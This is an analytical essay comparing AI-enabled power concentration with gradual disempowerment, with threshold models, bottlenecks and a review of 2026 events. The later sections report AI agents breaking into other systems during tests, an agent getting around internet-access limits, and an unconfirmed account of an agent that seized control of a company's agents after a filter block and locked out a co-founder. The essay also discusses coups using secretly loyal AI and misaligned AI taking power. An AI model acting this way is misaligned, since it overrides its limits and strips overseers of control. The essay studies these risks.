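| Route to power concentration | Who has to adopt AI deeply |
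|---|---|
| Military coup with loyal, secretly loyal or hacked AI systems | One country's armed forces |
| Overwhelming lead from automated research | One developer |
| Outgrowing the rest of the world | One country, or a company with a complete set of automated industries |
| Governments stop needing citizens' taxes | Most employers, or a few extremely profitable firms |
| AI advice that favours its suppliers | Much of the public, using a few developers' models |

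A company would have to keep its lead for a very long time to outgrow the rest of the world. No company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output today. If one started at 1 per cent and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would reach half of world output in about 12 years and 99 per cent in about 24. During that time, rivals could copy its technology or governments could break it up.

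Only the first two routes clearly need just one or two institutions. Both could also involve a sudden seizure of power. That would fall outside gradual disempowerment, though years of gradual automation might make it possible.

Deep adoption by a few institutions could first concentrate power in a few people and later disempower everyone. The second stage would depend on misaligned AI or on a ruler who left nobody able to change the system. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt a coup with AI make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they have to trust it with force and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values after his death. If nobody alive could change those values, no human would control the country any more.

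### How could we tell the two outcomes apart?

A company whose owner controls its AI can look the same from outside as one whose owner does not. Three observations would help tell them apart.

One test is whether leaders can change the aims of their AI systems. Elon Musk apparently could, since Twitter's engineers raised the ranking of his posts after he complained. In a more demanding test, a leader would order a change and then have outsiders check the results, as the heiress did with her river.

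It also matters whether leaders make such changes even when that puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic kept two limits on the military use of Claude and lost the Pentagon's business as a result, so its leaders could still act against commercial pressure. If leaders with very different beliefs all ended up running their companies the same way, that would suggest competition was determining their decisions. The leaders would probably still be in charge if their companies differed in ways that matched their personal beliefs.

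The last test is whether the public can remove the leaders and whether removing them changes anything. If an election replaces every minister but the ministries' AI systems keep pursuing the same aims, voters have not regained control, unless they wanted those aims to stay.

| Can leaders change the aims? | Do they when it is costly? | Can the public remove them? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
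| Yes | Yes | Yes | The public keeps a say |
| Yes | Yes | No | Power concentration |
| Yes | Almost never | Either | Competition decides, and human control may become nominal |
| No | They cannot | Either | Disempowerment, even if elections continue |

These observations can mislead. A chief executive who never changes her AI's aims may just like the results, so the best evidence comes from cases where a leader has publicly said they wanted something else. Institutions in the same country could also fall into different rows. For example, a president might fully control the army while nobody directs the economy.

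### Why do the remedies differ?

Breaking up a dominant AI developer would help prevent power concentration, because no single owner would control the best models. But it could make disempowerment more likely by creating more competitors, none of which could slow down for human review without falling behind. A single national project would reduce the pressure to compete but give its leaders enormous power. 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario begins this way.

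RAND's proposal to require a minimum human presence in important decisions has a similar problem. It would help against disempowerment, but a dictator could satisfy a weak version of it by himself. To prevent power concentration, a rule would have to require the agreement of several people who can each refuse independently. Researchers have suggested that military AI should need authorisation from more than one person for major actions and should follow the law even when its operator objects. Stronger government oversight could stop a company from seizing power, but it could also make it easier for officials to do so.

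Davidson thinks work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and can use AI to help solve it. He also warns against keeping decisions from truly aligned AI, which might make them better than people do. If power concentration is the main danger, whom the AI obeys matters more than how many decisions it makes. But waiting is safe only if people can still act when the problem becomes obvious. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would achieve little once AI had automated all economic and military activity.

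Some measures help in both cases. Audits could look for secret loyalties to a person and for aims that no person chose. Whistleblower protections would help employees report either.

The two outcomes would also have much the same early signs. Fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, human approval would increasingly be a formality, and governments would get more of their money from AI companies. Most people might not feel worse off. Duvenaud told Wiblin that goods and services could become much cheaper and people could live comfortably for a long time despite having lost influence. At that stage, mainly the people running the institutions would be able to tell which outcome was happening, and even they might not be able to.

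People who disagree about which outcome is more likely therefore have reason to respond to the same warnings. They might also find allies among the powerful. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including some of today's elites and people at AI companies that had fallen behind.

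## Would deep adoption by a few institutions spread, stall or be reversed?

How long people have to act on these warnings depends on what happens after a few institutions adopt AI deeply. If other organisations follow, narrow adoption becomes broad, and the two hypotheses describe two stages of one process. Adoption could also stall after the first few, or opponents could force early adopters to give work back to people.

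### How early adopters pull others along

The most familiar way for adoption to spread is through price competition. Suppose two lenders each pay 4 per cent for the money they lend, lose 2 per cent to defaults and spend 2 per cent on staff, so they have to charge at least 8 per cent. One of them lets AI make its lending decisions, cuts staff costs to 0.5 per cent and charges 6.5 per cent. The other must then automate too, lend at a loss or lose borrowers to its rival.

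Pivotal institutions face less of this pressure because people can't easily leave them. A tax office keeps its taxpayers even if it works slowly. But armed forces have rivals abroad, and Hegseth's strategy memo cited the danger of moving too slowly to justify the Pentagon's haste.

But pivotal institutions can impose requirements on others. If a supermarket chain requires suppliers to confirm every order within ten seconds, day or night, a farm cooperative with two clerks can't comply without automating. Customers can have the same effect. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base. If this continues, shops may need software that can deal with the agents. Requirements can also limit AI adoption, as when the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

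Managers also imitate one another, especially when they can't tell whether a technology is profitable. McKinsey found that more large companies were scaling AI agents, although the share reporting any effect on earnings had barely changed. Imitation would explain this, but companies could also be investing before they see results. A manager can see that a rival has bought AI agents but not which decisions the agents are allowed to make, so imitation probably spreads the use of agents faster than the practice of letting them make decisions.

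The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people are too quick to assume that competition will overcome every obstacle. Companies still face court cases, regulation, old computer systems and staff habits. Competition gives them a reason to remove these obstacles, but knowing that isn't enough to predict how long it will take.

### When does one adopter start a cascade?

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how behaviour spreads through a crowd. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to companies under any of the three kinds of pressure.

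Suppose one large lender has 30 per cent of a market and seven small lenders have 10 per cent each. Each small lender lets AI decide its loans once automated lenders hold a certain share of the market. The seven thresholds are 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent.

The large lender automates first, for its own reasons, which brings the automated share to 30 per cent. That is enough for the first small lender to automate too, which raises the share to 40 per cent. This is enough for the second, and so on until all eight lenders have automated.

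Now suppose the second small lender has many older customers who insist on meeting a loan officer, so its threshold is 50 per cent instead of 40. The automated share then stops at 40 per cent, because every remaining lender has a higher threshold.

| What happens | Lenders that automate | Final share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| The large lender goes first | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| The large lender goes first, but one threshold rises from 40 to 50 per cent | 2 of 8 | 40% |
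| A small lender goes first and the large one waits | 1 of 8 | 10% |

Raising that one threshold increases the small lenders' average threshold only from 60 to about 61 per cent. A survey of lenders' willingness to automate would therefore have found almost no difference between a market that automated completely and one that stopped at 40 per cent. The size of the first adopter also matters, so institutions with a large market share have more influence over whether AI spreads.

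The cascade could also reverse. If the large lender went back to human loan officers, the small lenders with the highest thresholds would no longer face enough automated rivals to justify automation. They would go back too, which would reduce the pressure on the rest, until no lender used automation. But this would happen only if the lenders had automated reluctantly and still had loan officers.

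Nobody has measured such thresholds for AI, and real companies watch particular rivals instead of the whole market. The model shows that a single adopter can start a cascade, but not that this usually happens.

### The case for stalling

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the productivity gains were still hard to find in the statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

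They expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone would commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. When organisations try newer methods, they may find problems only after deployment. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

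An AI system can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, but a self-driving car that learns by trial and error on public roads will kill people. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes two sources of delay: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to have a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

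Financial firms have adopted AI faster than the list of 50 uses suggests, since several banks already let machine-learning models decide credit card applications. Errors may harm applicants without affecting the bank much. If a model wrongly rejects a good borrower, the bank loses a little interest and may never find out about the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit delegation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They accept that companies cut corners when other people suffer the consequences, and they want regulation to correct this. But a company can make very few mistakes and still leave people with no say over what it does, and customers and safety inspectors would have little reason to punish it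 for that.

The essay also leaves out military AI, and it concedes that one company could be so large that a failure of its AI would be catastrophic, for example if an AI agent controlled nearly every consumer device. It treats such concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents. Its argument for slow adoption therefore gives little reassurance about some of the institutions that matter most to the narrow hypothesis.

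In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. A government could also use AI against its opponents before the rest of the economy adopted it, though its own security services would still need to adopt it.

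In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Slow adoption doesn't rule out deep delegation at the top of a company. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. This is a puzzled reader's summary, but it is consistent with the theory. Even if a company takes decades to change how its warehouses work, its chief executive could start following an AI system's advice with just a subscription.

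### Would bottlenecks keep people in control?

Economists have another reason to expect slow change. Charles Jones of Stanford has studied weak links, the steps in a production process that limit the output of the whole process, and has applied the idea to AI. If the steps depend on one another, improving the strong ones achieves little while a weak one remains.

Suppose a town's planning office handles building permits in ten steps, with one employee for each step, and each employee can process 100 applications a week. AI takes over nine of the steps and could process 1,000 applications a week, but the tenth step, a site visit, still needs a person. So the office still issues 100 permits a week, even though it has automated 90 per cent of its steps.

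The office could save nine salaries, or it could retrain some or all of those employees to inspect sites. It would issue 300 permits a week if two of them retrained and 1,000 if all nine did. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study a related effect in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, when machines take over some tasks, workers have more time for the rest and do them better, so their pay can rise while automation is only partial.

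An O-ring process is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In such a process, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others. If ten steps each go right 99 per cent of the time, the whole process goes right about 90 per cent of the time. If AI does nine of them and gets each right 95 per cent of the time, this falls to 62 per cent. A company might therefore keep its staff even if AI were nearly as good as they were at every step. But Gans and Goldfarb find that automating several tasks together can be profitable when automating one alone would not be, so a long stall could end suddenly.

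A bottleneck protects people's influence when their consent is needed to get past it. If a town can't issue a permit without a building inspector's consent, she can stop a dangerous building, and a strike by inspectors would halt construction. But if she only takes photographs and AI decides from them, she slows the process without having any say in the result. A shortage of electricity can also hold back automation for years without giving voters or workers any more influence.

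Automating the last human step also becomes more valuable as the other steps are automated. When every step could handle only 100 applications a week, automating the site visits alone would have produced no extra permits. Once AI has taken over the other nine steps, automating the site visits would produce 900 more permits a week, so the town has much more reason to replace its inspectors than it had at the start.

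Bottlenecks therefore mainly slow growth. They protect human influence where the people at the bottleneck can refuse and nobody can bypass them. Bottlenecks also matter less for armies and ministries, which can gain control over people without making the economy grow faster, though an army still depends on the technicians who repair its machines.

### The case for reversal

Jedlička expects people to fight back. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later. He also cites the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which the union demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better able to organise than those whom earlier machines replaced.

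He expects supporters of AI to organise too. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and businesses that depend on them could form a powerful group with an interest in defending it. The result would also differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. One country might reverse its adoption of AI while another continued.

Opposition might begin before AI becomes powerful enough to disempower anyone. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If people expect disempowerment, their opposition could then help prevent it.

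He admits that opposition can fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and governments that suppress a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will help security services prevent a revolution. Revolts can fail even against human soldiers, as the Luddites' did, but a fully automated army would remove any chance of soldiers changing sides.

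### What happened in 2026?

The events of 2026 offer an early test, because AI companies, their employees and politicians all tried to slow or control AI development.

By early August, more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", according to Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*. Pacing means limiting how fast AI advances without necessarily stopping it. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison with a car going 65 miles an hour, in which pausing would mean braking and pacing would mean not attaching a rocket engine. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, writes that the biggest question in this debate is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI.

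Developers also paused some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Both companies had found AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

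OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed the company's safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

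Political opposition grew after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that his resignation moved Congress and Parliament, and that politicians on three continents introduced "kill-switch" bills. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it odd that a junior researcher had such an effect, since others had given the same warnings for years.

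In Granovetter's model, one more voice can start a cascade if many people are already worried but each is waiting for others to speak. This could explain the reaction, which Mowshowitz was already calling a "preference cascade" in *AI #189* in October. But the explanation is easy to give afterwards, because nobody knew beforehand how many others each person was waiting for.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) accurately describes this as self-policing, since the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The government then set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that by mid-November, opponents had sued AI companies to make them stop, and activists had planned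 a protest at Anthropic.

OpenAI cut off its models' internet access and then resumed training. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after cancelling the earlier version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects. It is also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded to the new models' abilities with more monitoring and stricter filters.

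The new safeguards may not have solved the problem. Within about a week, an executive at one start-up reported that an agent running on the new model had taken over the company's group of AI agents after a content filter stopped the lead agent from working. The executive said it had also frozen the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling the group. Mowshowitz quotes this single account, which is unconfirmed.

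These events support Jedlička's claim that AI development produces opposition as well as momentum, but they don't yet amount to a social singularity. Cancelling the release delayed OpenAI by less than two months, and its next model was more capable at the kind of research that worries critics most. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents and test results inside the company, so it is unclear how much public opposition contributed.

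### Public control or the developer's choice?

OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results, cancelled the release and decided when to resume training. This is good evidence that people at OpenAI can still stop their own systems even when doing so somewhat harms the company, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone else can. In the previous section's terms, the pauses count against the claim that no human controls these companies, but they are consistent with power concentration.

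Outsiders had some influence. Employees organised, politicians held hearings, and both companies had reason to fear stricter laws. But a company that slows down to avoid regulation can speed up again when the fear passes. It would be stronger evidence of public control if a court or regulator kept a developer from resuming training when its managers wanted to.

Employees are also a limited check. They can warn the public, as Coxon did, but they can't make their managers listen. Mowshowitz reported in October that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. The letter's signatories turned to Washington because each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Pethokoukis writes that he had long doubted government would do much, or that profit-seeking companies would act without it. He also warns that the public may hear complaints about competitive pressure as "we don’t want to stop making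 money".

OpenAI returned with a new model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, which suggests that competition remained strong. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because OpenAI may have finished its safety work that week. A pause that lasted while a rival released a better model would be more convincing evidence that a developer could resist competitive pressure.

Governments would also need a way to tell whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. Scientific American says the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce, although large data centres are difficult to hide. In November, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using perplexity to measure pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). It would miss gains from later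 stages of training, which teach models to carry out long tasks. If companies calculated it themselves, outsiders would have to trust their figures.

Delaying a public release can widen the gap between a developer and everyone else. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access. He claimed that this would stop the frontier from advancing, though a rival might use the model to build a better one before the rule applied to that rival. But he was right that withholding a model from the public does little to limit a company that can still use it for its own research.

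None of these pauses returned work to people, either, because banks and software companies could keep using the models they already had while OpenAI stopped training new ones. It is harder for an institution to give up a model it already relies on than for a developer to stop training the next one. Trump's order to stop using Claude came much closer than the pauses to testing whether adoption can be reversed, and the Pentagon kept using Claude because it couldn't replace it in the middle of a war.

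### Is it easier to reverse adoption by a few?

A few institutions are easier to supervise than many. A regulator with 60 inspectors can assign 20 to each of three frontier developers, but if 60,000 companies have delegated their important decisions to AI, each inspector is responsible for 1,000 of them. When there are only a few institutions, the public can also see whom to protest against, as the activists at Anthropic's offices could.

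But a few powerful institutions can resist regulation more strongly. Suppose a rule would cost three companies $10 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $200 each. The total benefit would be $60 billion, twice the total cost. Each company would spend millions to defeat the rule, while few people would spend a day defending a $200 benefit. The government may also depend on the companies it is supposed to regulate. When the adopter is an army or a ministry, the government would have to restrain itself.

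Having only a few developers to regulate could also be a temporary advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan call controls that depend on a single chokepoint brittle, and they expect rival states to be able to match the leading models within months. They prefer to spread defences across society. This makes sense against hackers and terrorists, who could get a similar model elsewhere, but it is less persuasive for a country's own army, which remains a single institution however many companies offer it AI.

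Broad adoption would be harder to undo all at once, because millions of customers and employees would depend on it. But people could undo it one place at a time. A hospital could bring back its radiologists even if banks kept using AI, and one country could keep human judges while its neighbours replaced theirs. The places that kept people in these jobs would preserve skills that others might need later. If a country's only army or tax authority adopted AI, fewer places in that country would preserve the skills needed to reverse the change.

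Delay could make reversal harder in either case. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments keep moving their experts from prevention to the latest visible crisis, until nobody is left who could take decisions back from AI. In his simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These timelines come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real institutions. He proposes protecting budgets for prevention and requiring that people always deliberate on some major decisions themselves. Neither remedy depends on the timelines.

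The order in which institutions automate may matter as much as how many do. A government can still enforce a court order against an AI developer as long as people do the work of police, judges and officials. If the security services automate first, opponents may know which institution to change but have no way to make it comply.
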